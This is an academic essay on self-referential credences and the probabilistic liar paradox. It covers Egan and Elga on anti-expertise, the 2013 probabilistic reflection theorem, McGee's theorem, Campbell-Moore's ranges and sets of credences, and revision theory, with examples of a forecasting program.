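In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish between learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it tracks the truth poorly, and learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. They argue that these discoveries call for very different responses. A hiker should ignore a compass whose needle spins at random, but can still use one that always points south by reading it in reverse.

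Suppose you learn that your predictions of football results are wrong nine times out of ten. You should reverse them. Once you do, the reversed predictions are your current ones, and your record gives you no reason to think those are wrong. So it seems you can believe that you used to be an anti-expert, but not that you are one now.

Egan and Elga prove bounds on how mistaken you can reasonably take yourself to be. To see where such bounds come from, suppose you are coherent, know your own credences and have credence 0.9 in each of ten claims. The expected number of false claims is then one. Your credence that all ten are false can't exceed 0.1, and your credence that at least five are false can't exceed 0.2, because otherwise the expected number would be more than one. These limits hold however the claims are related.

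Some evidence makes this view hard to accept. Suppose a neurologist watches a device make many patients believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not, and then puts it on herself. If she is coherent and knows what she believes, she can't be confident that the device is working on her, however many trials she has seen. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that agents like us can sometimes accept such conclusions, and describes cases where regarding oneself as an anti-expert makes a real person more rational.

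Whatever the neurologist should believe, a reasoner can't escape the contradiction about π by refusing to believe that π is equivalent to "my credence in π is not at least 1/2", because that equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic. Campbell-Moore adds that equal credence in the two sides is enough for the contradiction, even without belief in the equivalence. Since we have to make sense of a reasoner who knows that it is an anti-expert about π, we could treat Alice the same way and let her learn her boss's rule.

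### Ignorance without incoherence

A coherent reasoner that accepts the equivalence cannot know its own credences exactly. Suppose its credence in π is 0.3. It must then also have credence 0.3 in the equivalent claim that its credence in π is below 1/2. So it is 70% confident that its credence in π is at least 1/2, even though that credence is actually 0.3.

The axioms of probability govern how credences fit together, but they don't require an agent's credences about its own credences to be correct. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even gross ignorance of what you believe need not be incoherent or expose you to a sure loss. A bookmaker who knows your credences could profit by betting with you about them, but one who knows tomorrow's weather could profit from you in the same way, and nobody considers ignorance of the weather incoherent.

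Still, a program that is 70% confident of a false claim about a number in its own memory has a serious defect. For π, the error can be small only if the credence is 1/2. A reasoner with credence 0.3 or 0.7 is mostly confident that its credence lies at least 0.2 away from its actual value. At exactly 1/2, the reasoner must be evenly split on whether its credence is below 1/2, but it can be certain that its credence is extremely close to 1/2.

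### Self-knowledge within any margin

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a coherent reasoner can have this kind of self-knowledge about all its credences at once. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities if a small error is acceptable. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explains the motive. A mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound, so an AI that required such a proof before trusting a successor might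 have to accept a weaker one each time.

The obvious way to demand self-knowledge is to require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, that

$$a < C(\varphi) < b \iff C(\text{“}a < C(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1.$$

Outside the quotation marks, C(φ) is the credence the reasoner actually has. Inside them, C is a symbol in the reasoner's language, and the reasoner can have true or false beliefs about its value.

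*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no coherent reasoner satisfies this principle. The counterexample is again λ, which is equivalent to "C(λ) is below 1". By the principle, C(λ) is below 1 exactly if the reasoner is certain that it is. Being certain of that is equivalent to being certain of λ, so C(λ) would be below 1 exactly if it equaled 1, which is impossible.

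The 2013 theorem keeps only one direction:

$$a < C(\varphi) < b \implies C(\text{“}a < C(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1.$$

If the reasoner's credence in rain is 0.4, it must be certain that this credence lies between 0.39 and 0.41, between 0.3999 and 0.4001, and within every other interval that has 0.4 strictly inside it, but it doesn't have to be certain that the figure is exactly 0.4. The principle also implies that if the reasoner gives any positive credence to "C(φ) is at least a and at most b", then that claim is true. It therefore gives zero credence to any claim that puts the figure too high or too low by a definite amount, however small.

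Now let G be equivalent to "C(G) is below p", for some p above 0 and at most 1.

- If C(G) were above p, the reasoner would be certain that it was above p. G would then have credence 0, which is not above p.
- If C(G) were below p, the reasoner would be certain that it was below p. G would then have credence 1, which is not below p.

So C(G) must be exactly p. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because any interval with p strictly inside it contains numbers on both sides of p. The reasoner can be certain that C(G) is within a billionth of p without knowing whether it is below p. To be coherent, the reasoner must then have credence p that C(G) is below p, and 1 − p that it is not.

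Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The reasoner gives it a credence of 0.3. It is certain that this credence is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001, but only 30% confident that it is below 0.3.

In the same way, π gets a credence of exactly 1/2, the most accurate credence a coherent reasoner can have, and this makes π false. But the reasoner can't use its own credence to work out that π is false, so it has no reason to move from 1/2 to 0.

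### How the proof works

In effect, the 2013 proof adds a vertical line to the graph of π's response function where the graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it. The line crosses the diagonal, which gives π a fixed point.

1. Consider every coherent way of assigning credences to the sentences of the language, including those that contain the symbol C, on which all theorems of the underlying mathematics get credence 1.
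2. For each such assignment P, list all the sentences "C(φ) is between a and b" for which P(φ) really is strictly between a and b. Together they describe P to within any margin.
3. Let f(P) be the set of assignments that give credence 1 to everything on P's list.
4. Find an assignment P that belongs to its own set f(P). It gives credence 1 to a correct description of itself, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

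If P(π) is 0.3, every assignment in f(P) assigns probability 1 to the credence in π being below 1/2, and so gives π a credence of 1. If P(π) is 0.7, every assignment in f(P) gives π a credence of 0. But if P(π) is exactly 1/2, the list doesn't determine whether the credence is below 1/2, and f(P) contains assignments giving π every credence from 0 to 1. These values form the vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

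An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution for all sentences together. Each assignment is a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The theorem requires the set of coherent assignments to be non-empty, convex and compact. The set is convex because any weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent. Compactness means, roughly, that the set is bounded and contains its limits. Each set f(P) must also be non-empty and convex. It is never empty because we can always interpret the symbol C as P itself.

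The last condition explains why the principle uses intervals without their endpoints. It requires that if assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and the Qₙ approach Q, then Q belongs to f(P). If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, so is Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. The corresponding Qₙ then assign probability 1 to "C(φ) is between a and b", and so does Q. If endpoints counted, P(φ) could equal a while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly below a, and this step would fail.

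### What the reasoner gets wrong

The sentence λ is the case of G where p is 1, so the reasoner gives it a credence of 1. But λ is equivalent to "C(λ) is below 1", which is false. The reasoner is therefore certain of a false claim about itself.

The reasoner is certain that C(λ) is below 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that C(λ) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above 1 − 1/n for each ordinary whole number n. It therefore believes that C(λ) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, an amount greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. No ordinary number is that close to 1 without being equal to it, so the reasoner's beliefs can be true only in a non-standard model, which contains extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones. Although the reasoner is certain of the claim for each ordinary n, it gives credence 0 to the general claim that C(λ) is above 1 − 1/n for every n,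 because the general claim is incompatible with C(λ) being below 1.

The reasoner also can't believe that it satisfies the reflection principle. The general statement of the principle is true, but the reasoner gives it a credence of 0. The diagonal construction allows λ to be the sentence "C(λ) is below 1" itself. The reasoner is certain that C(λ) is below 1. If the general principle held, C would then give that sentence a credence of 1. Since the sentence is λ, C(λ) would be 1, which contradicts what the reasoner is certain of.

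One of the theorem's authors, in the discussion below *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, compares the remaining error to rounding in computer arithmetic, where programmers also don't rely on exact comparisons between numbers. That seems reasonable for most purposes, but it is less reassuring for the noon sentence, which depends entirely on an exact comparison.

The same discussion shows that near-perfect self-knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose an agent can take option A, which pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, or option B, which always pays $5. Let G be equivalent to "C(G) is below 0.1", so that the agent's credence in G is 0.1. Option A then seems worth $9. But suppose the agent compares the options by asking how likely G is on the supposition that it takes each one, and it is certain that it will take B. The reflection principle then doesn't constrain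 its beliefs on the supposition that it takes A. It may consider G more than 50% likely on that supposition, value A at less than $5, and take B. Its certainty about taking B is then correct, and nothing in its beliefs reveals the mistake.

### McGee's theorem

Many constructions that allow larger errors about one's own credences still cannot avoid the infinitesimals. This follows from a theorem that the logician Vann McGee published in 1985, originally about truth. Campbell-Moore applies it to probability, crediting Hannes Leitgeb with the idea.

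Campbell-Moore represents a reasoner's uncertainty by a set of possible worlds. In each world, the reasoner gives some weight to each set of worlds that might contain the actual one. These weights can differ between worlds, so the reasoner may be unsure of its own credences. Its credence in a sentence at a given world is the weight it gives there to the set of worlds where the sentence is true. The problem is to decide which sentences are true in each world so that sentences about the reasoner's credences match the credences it has there.

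This is impossible if there are finitely many worlds and each contains only the ordinary whole numbers. With infinitely many worlds, it is still impossible if the weights are countably additive. Countable additivity implies that a reasoner who is certain of each claim in an infinite list is certain that they are all true. The proof uses a sentence γ equivalent to "It is not the case that I am certain of γ, certain that I am certain of γ, and so on without end".

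1. Suppose γ is false in some world. In that world, the reasoner is certain of γ, certain that it is certain of γ, and so on.
2. It is therefore certain of each claim in the list "I am certain of γ", "I am certain that I am certain of γ", and so on. By countable additivity, it is certain that the whole list is true, which means that γ is false. But it is also certain of γ, so it is incoherent.
3. So γ is true in every world, and in every world the reasoner is certain of γ. Since this holds in every world, the reasoner is also certain that it is certain of γ, and so on without end. But then γ is false.

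The proof never assumes that the reasoner knows its own credences, so giving up introspection isn't enough.

The 2013 construction is compatible with this theorem because its models are non-standard, meaning they contain extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones. Its weights over those models can be countably additive. But "for every n" also covers the extra numbers, so the reasoner can be certain of a claim about each ordinary n without being certain of the general claim. The case of λ shows that this happens in any construction that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle. Campbell-Moore leaves open whether a solution exists with ordinary numbers and weights that are not countably additive.

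Cieśliński and colleagues keep the ordinary numbers and give up countable additivity in another way. Their axioms for finitely additive probability don't require self-knowledge and can be interpreted in ordinary arithmetic. In the interpretation used to prove this, every credence is 0 or 1, so the reasoner is badly wrong about itself. If its credence in π is 0, it is certain that this credence is at least 1/2, and if its credence in π is 1, it is certain that this credence is below 1/2.

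When they add countable additivity, the axioms remain consistent but become ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property they prove that each particular number has it and also that some number lacks it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction. The certainties of the 2013 reasoner have the same defect, as λ shows. However, the forum post *Infinitesimally False* argues that philosophers were too quick to abandon a promising theory of truth because of ω-inconsistency. The defect also seems easier to tolerate in a reasoner's beliefs about itself than in a theory meant to be true, since the 2013 reasoner is never wrong about its own credences by more than an infinitesimal amount.

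### A program that can read its own source code

The 2013 proof shows that suitable credences exist, but no program can calculate them. A program that always gives an answer can't even give every theorem of arithmetic a credence above 1/2 and every sentence that arithmetic refutes a credence below 1/2, and coherence requires much more than that.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine how far coherent credences in arithmetic are from being computable. They first consider Gaifman's condition, under which the credence that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that at least one number up to n has it. A coherent reasoner who meets this condition must have credence 1 in every truth of arithmetic and 0 in every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can even define such credences.

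The 2013 reasoner violates Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues show that when this condition is dropped, some coherent credences can be computed in the limit, meaning that a procedure produces a series of guesses that converges on the right figure, but no one can tell at any stage how close the latest guess is. They conclude that for finite beings, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Their construction also doesn't require the credences to satisfy a reflection principle, so it doesn't show that the 2013 credences can be computed even in this weak sense.

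Access to source code creates a further problem. In the 2013 theorem, C is a new symbol whose values the underlying mathematics doesn't determine, so the reasoner can doubt which side of 1/2 its credence in π is on. Suppose we replace C with the code of a program that always stops and prints an exact figure. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that coherent credences must give probability 1 to the output of any computation that stops, because arithmetic can prove what the output is. If the program's code prints 0.5 for π, a coherent program must be certain that it prints exactly 0.5. Coherence then requires the exact self-knowledge that the reasoner was supposed to give up, and the contradiction returns.

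So a program that always prints an exact credence can't be fully coherent. It must be less than certain of some provable claims, and some of these may concern its own output. Access to its code doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the code specifies a calculation without giving the result. If the forecasting program tried to predict its noon figure by simulating itself, it would have to simulate the simulation too, and would never finish. Computable methods can only approach coherence over time.

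A developer could, however, make the forecasting program harmlessly uncertain about its noon figure. Suppose the program calculates 0.5 for the noon sentence and then adds a random error of up to 0.001 in either direction before publishing. In the morning it can read all of its code, be certain that the figure will lie between 0.499 and 0.501, and have a credence of 0.5 that the figure will be below 1/2. Until it reads the published figure, the program is in nearly the same state as the 2013 reasoner.

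## Giving problem sentences a range of probabilities

The 2013 construction gives π a single credence of 1/2, but the reasoner can't know exactly what that credence is. Another approach drops the requirement that every sentence have a single probability. Campbell-Moore developed two versions. In one, a problem sentence has only a lowest and a highest probability. In the other, the reasoner has a set of coherent credence functions instead of one. Both build on Saul Kripke's 1975 treatment of the liar paradox.

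### Kripke's stages

Kripke works out step by step which sentences are true, starting with no verdicts. The first stage covers sentences that don't mention truth, such as "0 = 0". Once we have a verdict on that sentence, we can evaluate "'0 = 0' is true" at the next stage, and a sentence about that sentence at the stage after. The liar, "This sentence is not true", never gets a verdict, because we would need a verdict on it before we could evaluate it.

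For compound sentences, Kripke mainly used a three-valued scheme from the logician Stephen Kleene. "A or B" is true once either part is true, false once both parts are false, and undecided otherwise. An "or" sentence made from "0 = 0" and the liar is therefore true, but one made from the liar and its negation is undecided.

Later stages add verdicts but never reverse them. The process may need infinitely many stages and then more after those, because a general claim can depend on verdicts about infinitely many sentences. But every stage that changes anything settles at least one more sentence, and there are only so many sentences to settle, so eventually a stage adds nothing. The verdicts are then at a fixed point, meaning that another round of evaluation returns the same ones.

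### From truth to probability

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) extends this process to sentences about probability, as Caie had done in a less general form in 2011. The extension requires several possible worlds and, for each world, a set of weights showing how likely the reasoner would consider every world if the given world were actual.

Suppose an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the reasoner only whether it is yellow. There is one world for each color. In the yellow world, the reasoner gives all the weight to that world. In the blue and red worlds, it gives weight 1/2 to each of those two. The evaluation then runs as follows:

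1. "The ball is blue" becomes true in the blue world and false in the others.
2. "The probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true in the blue and red worlds and false in the yellow one.
3. "It has probability 1 that the probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true in the blue and red worlds.

The process also has to handle sentences that are still undecided in some worlds. Suppose a sentence is true in one world, false in a second and undecided in a third, each with weight 1/3. Its probability could turn out to be 1/3 or 2/3. We can already say that it is at least 0.3 and below 0.7, but not yet whether it is at least 0.5. In general, "The probability of A is at least r" becomes true once the worlds where A is true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where A is false have a total weight above 1 − r, because the probability of A can then no longer reach r. If the sentence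 in our example is never decided in the third world, its probability keeps a range from 1/3 to 2/3.

The process never decides π, which is equivalent to "The probability of π is not at least 1/2". At the start, π is undecided in every world, so no weight falls on worlds where it is true or on worlds where it is false. "The probability of π is at least 1/2" therefore stays undecided, and so does π. The next stage starts from the same position, so at the fixed point the lowest probability of π is 0 and the highest is 1.

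If the reasoner gives rain a probability of 0.4, some related sentences get these ranges:

| Sentence | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| π | 0 | 1 |
| It will rain, or π | 0.4 | 1 |
| It will rain, and π | 0 | 0.4 |
| π or not π | 0 | 1 |

The last row breaks the axiom that every logical truth has probability 1. The lowest and highest probabilities still obey weaker axioms suited to Kleene's logic, in which "π or not π" is not a logical truth. A reasoner who accepts this gives up some very basic reasoning about π, but not about rain.

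In return, nobody has to decide in advance which sentences to exclude. In the earlier example, a user asks whether every figure the forecasting program publishes at noon will be below 1/2. If another figure is 0.6, the process settles the question as soon as it reaches that figure. If all the others are below 1/2, the question stays undecided.

The construction also works with ordinary whole numbers and countably additive weights. McGee's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that every sentence is either true or false in each world. With countably additive weights, a version of Gaifman's condition holds for both ends of the range, unlike in the 2013 construction.

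Campbell-Moore makes the final theory two-valued by what logicians call closing off. Once the process has reached a fixed point, any claim that a sentence is true, or that its probability is at least some number, counts as false unless the process made it true. "The probability of π is at least 1/2" was undecided, so it now counts as false. Since π is equivalent to the negation of that claim, π now holds. But it also holds in the theory that π isn't true and that its probability isn't above 0, which is an uncomfortable combination. *An Order-Theoretic Approach to Kripkean Theories of Probability and Truth* generalizes the construction to other three- and four-valued schemes and avoids closing off. But then the claim that π isn't true is undecided too, so it can't be stated in the theory.

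### Introspection with a truth predicate

In the proof that no credence in π is both coherent and introspective, introspection takes us from a fact about the reasoner's credence to certainty about that fact. Campbell-Moore restates the principle so that it starts from the truth of a sentence:

- If "The probability of A is at least r" is true, then this sentence has probability 1.
- If "The probability of A is not at least r" is true, then this sentence has probability 1.

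The change usually makes no difference, because calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it, but it matters for π. In the closed-off theory, the probability of π is not at least 1/2. The original principle would require the reasoner to be certain of this, and therefore of π, which leads to the contradiction. The restated principle requires certainty only if "The probability of π is not at least 1/2" is true, and that sentence never gets a truth value. Campbell-Moore proves that both restated principles hold at every consistent fixed point if the reasoner is certain of its own weights, as it is in the urn example.

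Johannes Stern originally proposed this strategy for principles about necessity. Stern argues that we use the word "true" to move between a sentence and its name, so other concepts shouldn't do this on their own. Campbell-Moore found that only the second principle needs restating to avoid the contradiction. The version for "at least" is consistent as it stands, but changing only one of the two would seem ad hoc.

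This is a reply to Caie's argument that introspection gives us a reason to accept incoherence. It doesn't show that the original two principles are compatible, though, because introspection no longer applies to π and the ranges obey a weaker form of coherence.

### Sets of credence functions

Many researchers already represent uncertainty with sets of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists uses in statistics, linguistics and behavioral economics, among other fields. In a standard example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are yellow, and the other 60 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. A reasoner could represent this evidence with the set of all probabilities for red from 0 to 2/3.

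Campbell-Moore has a different reason for using sets, which is that no single credence in π is stable. The evidence about π isn't thin, since π is provably equivalent to a claim about the reasoner's credence.

To test a set, we work out which sentences would be true if each credence function in it gave the reasoner's credences, then calculate the resulting probabilities. The set is a stable state if the results together form the original set. For a single claim, this means that applying the claim's response function to every credence in the set gives the same set back.

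A credence of 0 in the probabilistic liar, π, makes π true, so the result is 1, while a credence of 1 makes π false, so the result is 0. The set {0, 1} therefore maps to itself. The only other set that does is the empty set, because 0 and 1 are the only possible results and each leads to the other.

**The handstand.** You will succeed at a handstand if and only if your credence that you will succeed is at least 1/2. A credence of 0 leads to 0 and a credence of 1 leads to 1, so there are three stable states: {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. The first two are ordinary certainty of failure and of success.

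**The free throw.** Campbell-Moore adapts this example from Caie. You have credence 0.1 that you will make a free throw whatever you believe, and credence 0.9 that you will make it if and only if your credence in success is below 1/2. If your credence in success is below 1/2, you make the throw in both cases, so the result is 1. If it is at least 1/2, you make the throw only in the first case, so the result is 0.1. The stable state is {0.1, 1}.

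We can extend the test to claims whose chance varies with the reasoner's credence, x. For the frightened actor, the chance is 0.7 − 0.5x, so replacing each credence with the chance it produces halves the distance between any two credences. A stable set therefore can't contain two different credences, and its only member must be the fixed point, about 0.47. For the gradual version of Alice's promotion, the chance is 1 − x, so every set that is symmetrical around 0.5 is stable, including {0.5}, {0.3, 0.7} and the whole interval from 0 to 1. Stability alone doesn't determine which set she should have, but a single credence of 0.5 seems the obvious choice.

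Sets of probability functions preserve much more of ordinary probability than ranges do. Every function in a stable set is coherent, so "π or not π" has probability 1 in all of them. One function gives 0 to π and 1 to its negation, and the other does the reverse. If we knew only that each sentence had a range from 0 to 1, we couldn't tell that the two probabilities always sum to 1.

Neither credence in {0, 1} recommends itself, but each recommends the other. The set is stable in the sense that it contains exactly the credences that its members recommend. Campbell-Moore therefore insists that the whole set is the reasoner's state. It does not represent our uncertainty about which of the two credences is right.

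Some philosophers require a set of probabilities to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. One reason is that the prices at which someone will buy and sell bets reveal only the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. A convex set containing 0 and 1 must also contain every number between them, including 0.5. Campbell-Moore rejects the requirement because no credence in π makes 0.5 the credence to adopt.

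These examples consider one sentence at a time, and a set that is stable for every sentence in the language is harder to find. Campbell-Moore's general proof that stable sets exist doesn't rule out the empty set, which can't be anyone's state of belief. Suppose we use ordinary whole numbers and a reasoner who is certain of all facts that don't involve its credences. Each function in a stable set must result from another function in the set, which must result from another, and so on without end. McGee's sentence γ is then true relative to one of these functions exactly if it is false relative to some function further back. This leads to a contradiction much as in McGee's theorem, so only the empty set is stable. A later paper by Campbell-Moore, *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles*, describes a related model in which a reasoner's judgments need to include only their finite consequences.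 That may help, since the contradiction depends on the whole infinite chain.

### Measuring the accuracy of a range or a set

Campbell-Moore also asks whether accuracy considerations support these states. For ranges, Campbell-Moore scores the two ends separately. A sentence with no truth value counts as false for the lower end and as true for the upper end, so the range from 0 to 1 for π has no error at either end. Under suitable conditions, including a strictly proper score, the fixed points are exactly the states that minimize their own expected inaccuracy.

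Campbell-Moore suggests that the inaccuracy of a set of credences should be a set of numbers. If π is true, for example, the squared errors of {0, 1} are 1 and 0. We can find the most accurate credence from the perspective of each credence in the set, and together these form {0, 1} again. But Campbell-Moore acknowledges that it isn't clear what it means to minimize a set of numbers, so this is more a plan for an accuracy argument than a finished one.

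Several authors have shown that a score that gives each set a single number, though simpler, cannot be strictly proper for both sets and single credences. Suppose the set {0, 1} gets the same penalty whether the claim is true or false. A credence of 0.5 has a Brier penalty of 0.25 in either case. If the set's penalty is 0.25 or more, the set is never more accurate than a credence of 0.5. If it is less than 0.25, someone with a credence of 0.5 should expect to become more accurate by switching to the set. So no penalty gives both this person and someone who holds the set an accuracy-based reason to keep their current beliefs.

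*Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* argues that such results don't count against imprecise credences if we understand those credences as indeterminate. On this reading, it is unsettled which precise credence the reasoner has, and we can score each candidate in the usual way. That seems a good reply for the urn with an unknown number of red marbles. It works less well for π, because each candidate would be a bad credence to have. If it were unsettled whether the reasoner's credence was 0 or 1, the credence would be completely wrong either way.

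### A reasoner that knows its own set

The philosopher Jack Spencer pointed out to Campbell-Moore that if the reasoner's mental state is the whole set, an introspective reasoner should be able to recognize this. The conflict between coherence and introspection then returns.

For example, take a sentence equivalent to "Not every credence in my set for this sentence is at least 1/2", and suppose the reasoner is certain which credences are in its set.

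- If every credence in the set is at least 1/2, the sentence is false and the reasoner can work this out. Every credence in the set should then be 0.
- If some credence in the set is below 1/2, the sentence is true and the reasoner can work this out too. Every credence in the set should then be 1.

This is the original proof with sets in place of numbers. The construction avoids it only because its language can't refer to the whole set. It evaluates a sentence about "the reasoner's credence" using one function in the set at a time. Campbell-Moore leaves the problem to future research.

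The same issue affects beliefs about other people's credences. Suppose Ann's credences in heads are {0.1, 0.9} and Owen knows this. Campbell-Moore suggests that Owen's credences in "Ann's credence in heads is not at least 1/2" should be {0, 1}, because the claim is true for one of her credences and false for the other. Owen thus becomes imprecise just by thinking about Ann, even though he knows everything there is to know about her state. It seems more natural for him to be certain that her credences are divided. The same question arises when Owen predicts his own later imprecise credences. On Campbell-Moore's proposal, a program that knows its credences in the noon sentence will be {0, 1} at noon should also have credences {0, 1} in that sentence today.

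Bowen recommends suspending judgment about the probabilistic liar. On Bowen's view, suspending judgment is an attitude, different from having no attitude at all, and imprecise credences represent it. This gives a principled reason to relax the demand for a single coherent credence function. But the paradox returns with a sentence about suspended judgment, such as "Either my credence in this sentence is below 1/2 or I suspend judgment about it". Suspending judgment would make this sentence true, and a reasoner who knew it was suspending judgment could work this out. Bowen treats the returning paradox as a second problem that needs its own answer.

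Bowen answers that the reasoner's attitude to such a sentence can be indeterminate, so there is no fact about whether the reasoner suspends judgment. This blocks the last step, because the reasoner can't recognize an attitude that it doesn't determinately have. But it may not end the problem, since a further sentence could mention indeterminate attitudes too.

Bowen also asks what attitude is right for indeterminate questions in general and defends a pluralist answer. In a poster, Bowen (2023) lists the liar alongside questions such as whether a borderline patch is red and whether a coin still spinning in the air will land heads. These cases have little in common, so they may call for different attitudes. In the same poster, Bowen describes credences of {0, 1} as maximally indeterminate, while credences of {0.6, 0.7, 0.75} still favor a claim.

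Campbell-Moore has continued to defend imprecision. A 2018 talk, *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, recommended it to anyone who would want to change their mind whatever belief they adopted. A book chapter, *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021), applies the idea to several cases discussed by philosophers as challenges for rationality and looks for indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves.

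### A program that publishes a range or abstains

Suppose the forecasting program may publish a range instead of a number, or decline to answer. If it publishes "0 to 1" for the noon sentence N, it has not given N a probability below 1/2, so N is false. A program with full information about its own policy can therefore give N probability 0 in the morning. It can't publish that 0 at noon, because doing so would make N true. It publishes the range to avoid a bad answer, so users shouldn't read the range as a report of the program's information about N. If N had ended with "or no single probability", the same published range would have made it true.

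The developer also has to decide how to score such answers. If abstaining carries no penalty, the program can get a perfect score by never answering. If the penalty is 0.25, the program has no reason to prefer abstaining to publishing 0.5. With a penalty of 0.2, the program does better by abstaining on N, where the lowest penalty it can get by publishing a probability is 0.25. But it will also abstain on ordinary questions whenever its credence p is between about 0.28 and 0.72, because the expected penalty for publishing p, which is p(1 − p), is above 0.2 in that range. Users would lose a large share of its useful rain forecasts just so that it could abstain on a few strange sentences.

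A program that abstains from a forecast may still have to act. Suppose it can bet a dollar on N at even odds, bet a dollar against it, or decline, and it uses the credences {0, 1} to decide. Betting on N wins a dollar according to one credence and loses a dollar according to the other. A common rule for imprecise credences, maximality, permits an option unless some other option is better according to every credence in the set. It permits all three options here, though it forbids paying ten cents to decline. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a forum post that defends indeterminate beliefs, acknowledges that maximality permits a very wide range of actions when beliefs are severely indeterminate. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here is declining.

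If the program can't decline, it needs a way to choose between permitted options. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* discusses the corresponding problem in ethics, where someone has to decide even when it is indeterminate what they ought to do. The forum post notes that a best guess made under pressure doesn't have to be what one believes. So the program could bet as if its credence were 0.5 and still publish a range.

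For N, however, the program can do better than guess. Once it has committed to publishing "0 to 1", it can work out that N is false and bet against it. Campbell-Moore recommends the same policy for π, but with a credence instead of a published range. The policy requires the program to treat its own answer as evidence, and the credences {0, 1} don't reflect that evidence.

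## Revising credences without end

A reasoner whose credence in π is 0 should move to 1, and then back to 0, so neither credence is stable. Instead of holding both at once as the set {0, 1}, the reasoner could hold one at a time and switch whenever its current credence supports a different one. It would then have a single credence in every sentence at any given time and obey the ordinary axioms of probability, but it would never stop revising its credences.

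### Guess, evaluate, replace

The idea comes from the revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed independently as a response to the liar paradox. Gupta and Nuel Belnap published a book on it in 1993. We start with any guess about which sentences are true. We use the guess to evaluate every sentence, including those that contain the word "true", then replace the guess with the results and repeat. If the first guess is that nothing is true, "0 = 0" comes out true at the first evaluation and "'0 = 0' is true" at the second. The liar sentence switches between true and false at every evaluation. The theory classifies sentences by these patterns, and it counts the liar as paradoxical because it keeps switching.

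Campbell-Moore applies the same procedure to credences, again using weighted possible worlds. The old credences determine whether claims about credences are true, and the new credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. For π, the new credence is 1 if the old one was below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Each claim in the table starts with a credence of 0.3. The last two rows extend the rule to claims whose chance depends on the reasoner's credence. For these claims, the new credence is the chance that results from holding the old one.

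| Claim | Successive credences |
|---|---|
| Rain, which has weight 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, … |
| The handstand | 0.3, 0, 0, 0, … |
| π | 0.3, 1, 0, 1, … |
| The actor's audition (chance 0.7 − 0.5x) | 0.3, 0.55, 0.425, 0.4875, … |
| Alice's promotion, gradual version (chance 1 − x) | 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, … |

The actor's credences approach the fixed point at about 0.47. The handstand credences also settle, but where they settle depends on the starting guess. A start of 0.7, for example, leads to certainty of success. Alice's promotion has a fixed point at 0.5, but revision reaches it only by starting there. With the slightly inexact boss, whose response drops from 1 to 0 between credences of 0.50 and 0.51, the fixed point is at 0.505. Even a start of 0.504 leads to 0.6, then 0, then 1, and the credences keep alternating between 0 and 1.

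Even if the starting guess is incoherent, the next stage is coherent, because in every world exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true. But the reasoner's beliefs about its own credences are one stage out of date. When its credence in π is 1, it is also certain that its credence in π is below 1/2, which was true at the previous stage. Holding both certainties is coherent, since π is equivalent to the sentence saying that its credence in π is below 1/2, but introspection fails because the reasoner is wrong about its current credence.

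### After all the finite stages

As in Kripke's construction, some harmless general claims need stages beyond the finite ones. An example is the claim that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on without end. The first stage after the finite ones is a limit stage called ω. The stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow it, then another limit stage.

No stage comes immediately before ω, so the revision rule has nothing to revise there. Gupta and Belnap require a limit stage to keep any verdict that has settled by then. Herzberger adds that a sentence counts as true at a limit stage only if its verdict had settled on true. These rules work less well for credences, which can get closer and closer to a value without reaching it. A credence that runs through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on never settles, although 1 is the right value for the limit.

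Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, proposes carrying more than settled verdicts over to limit stages. If the credences have a closed property from some stage on, the limit stage should have it too. A property is closed if it still holds in the limit whenever it holds along the way. For example, "at most 1/2" is closed, but "below 1/2" is not, because 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on are all below 1/2 but approach 1/2 itself. Obeying the basic axioms of probability is a closed property, so limit stages are coherent as well.

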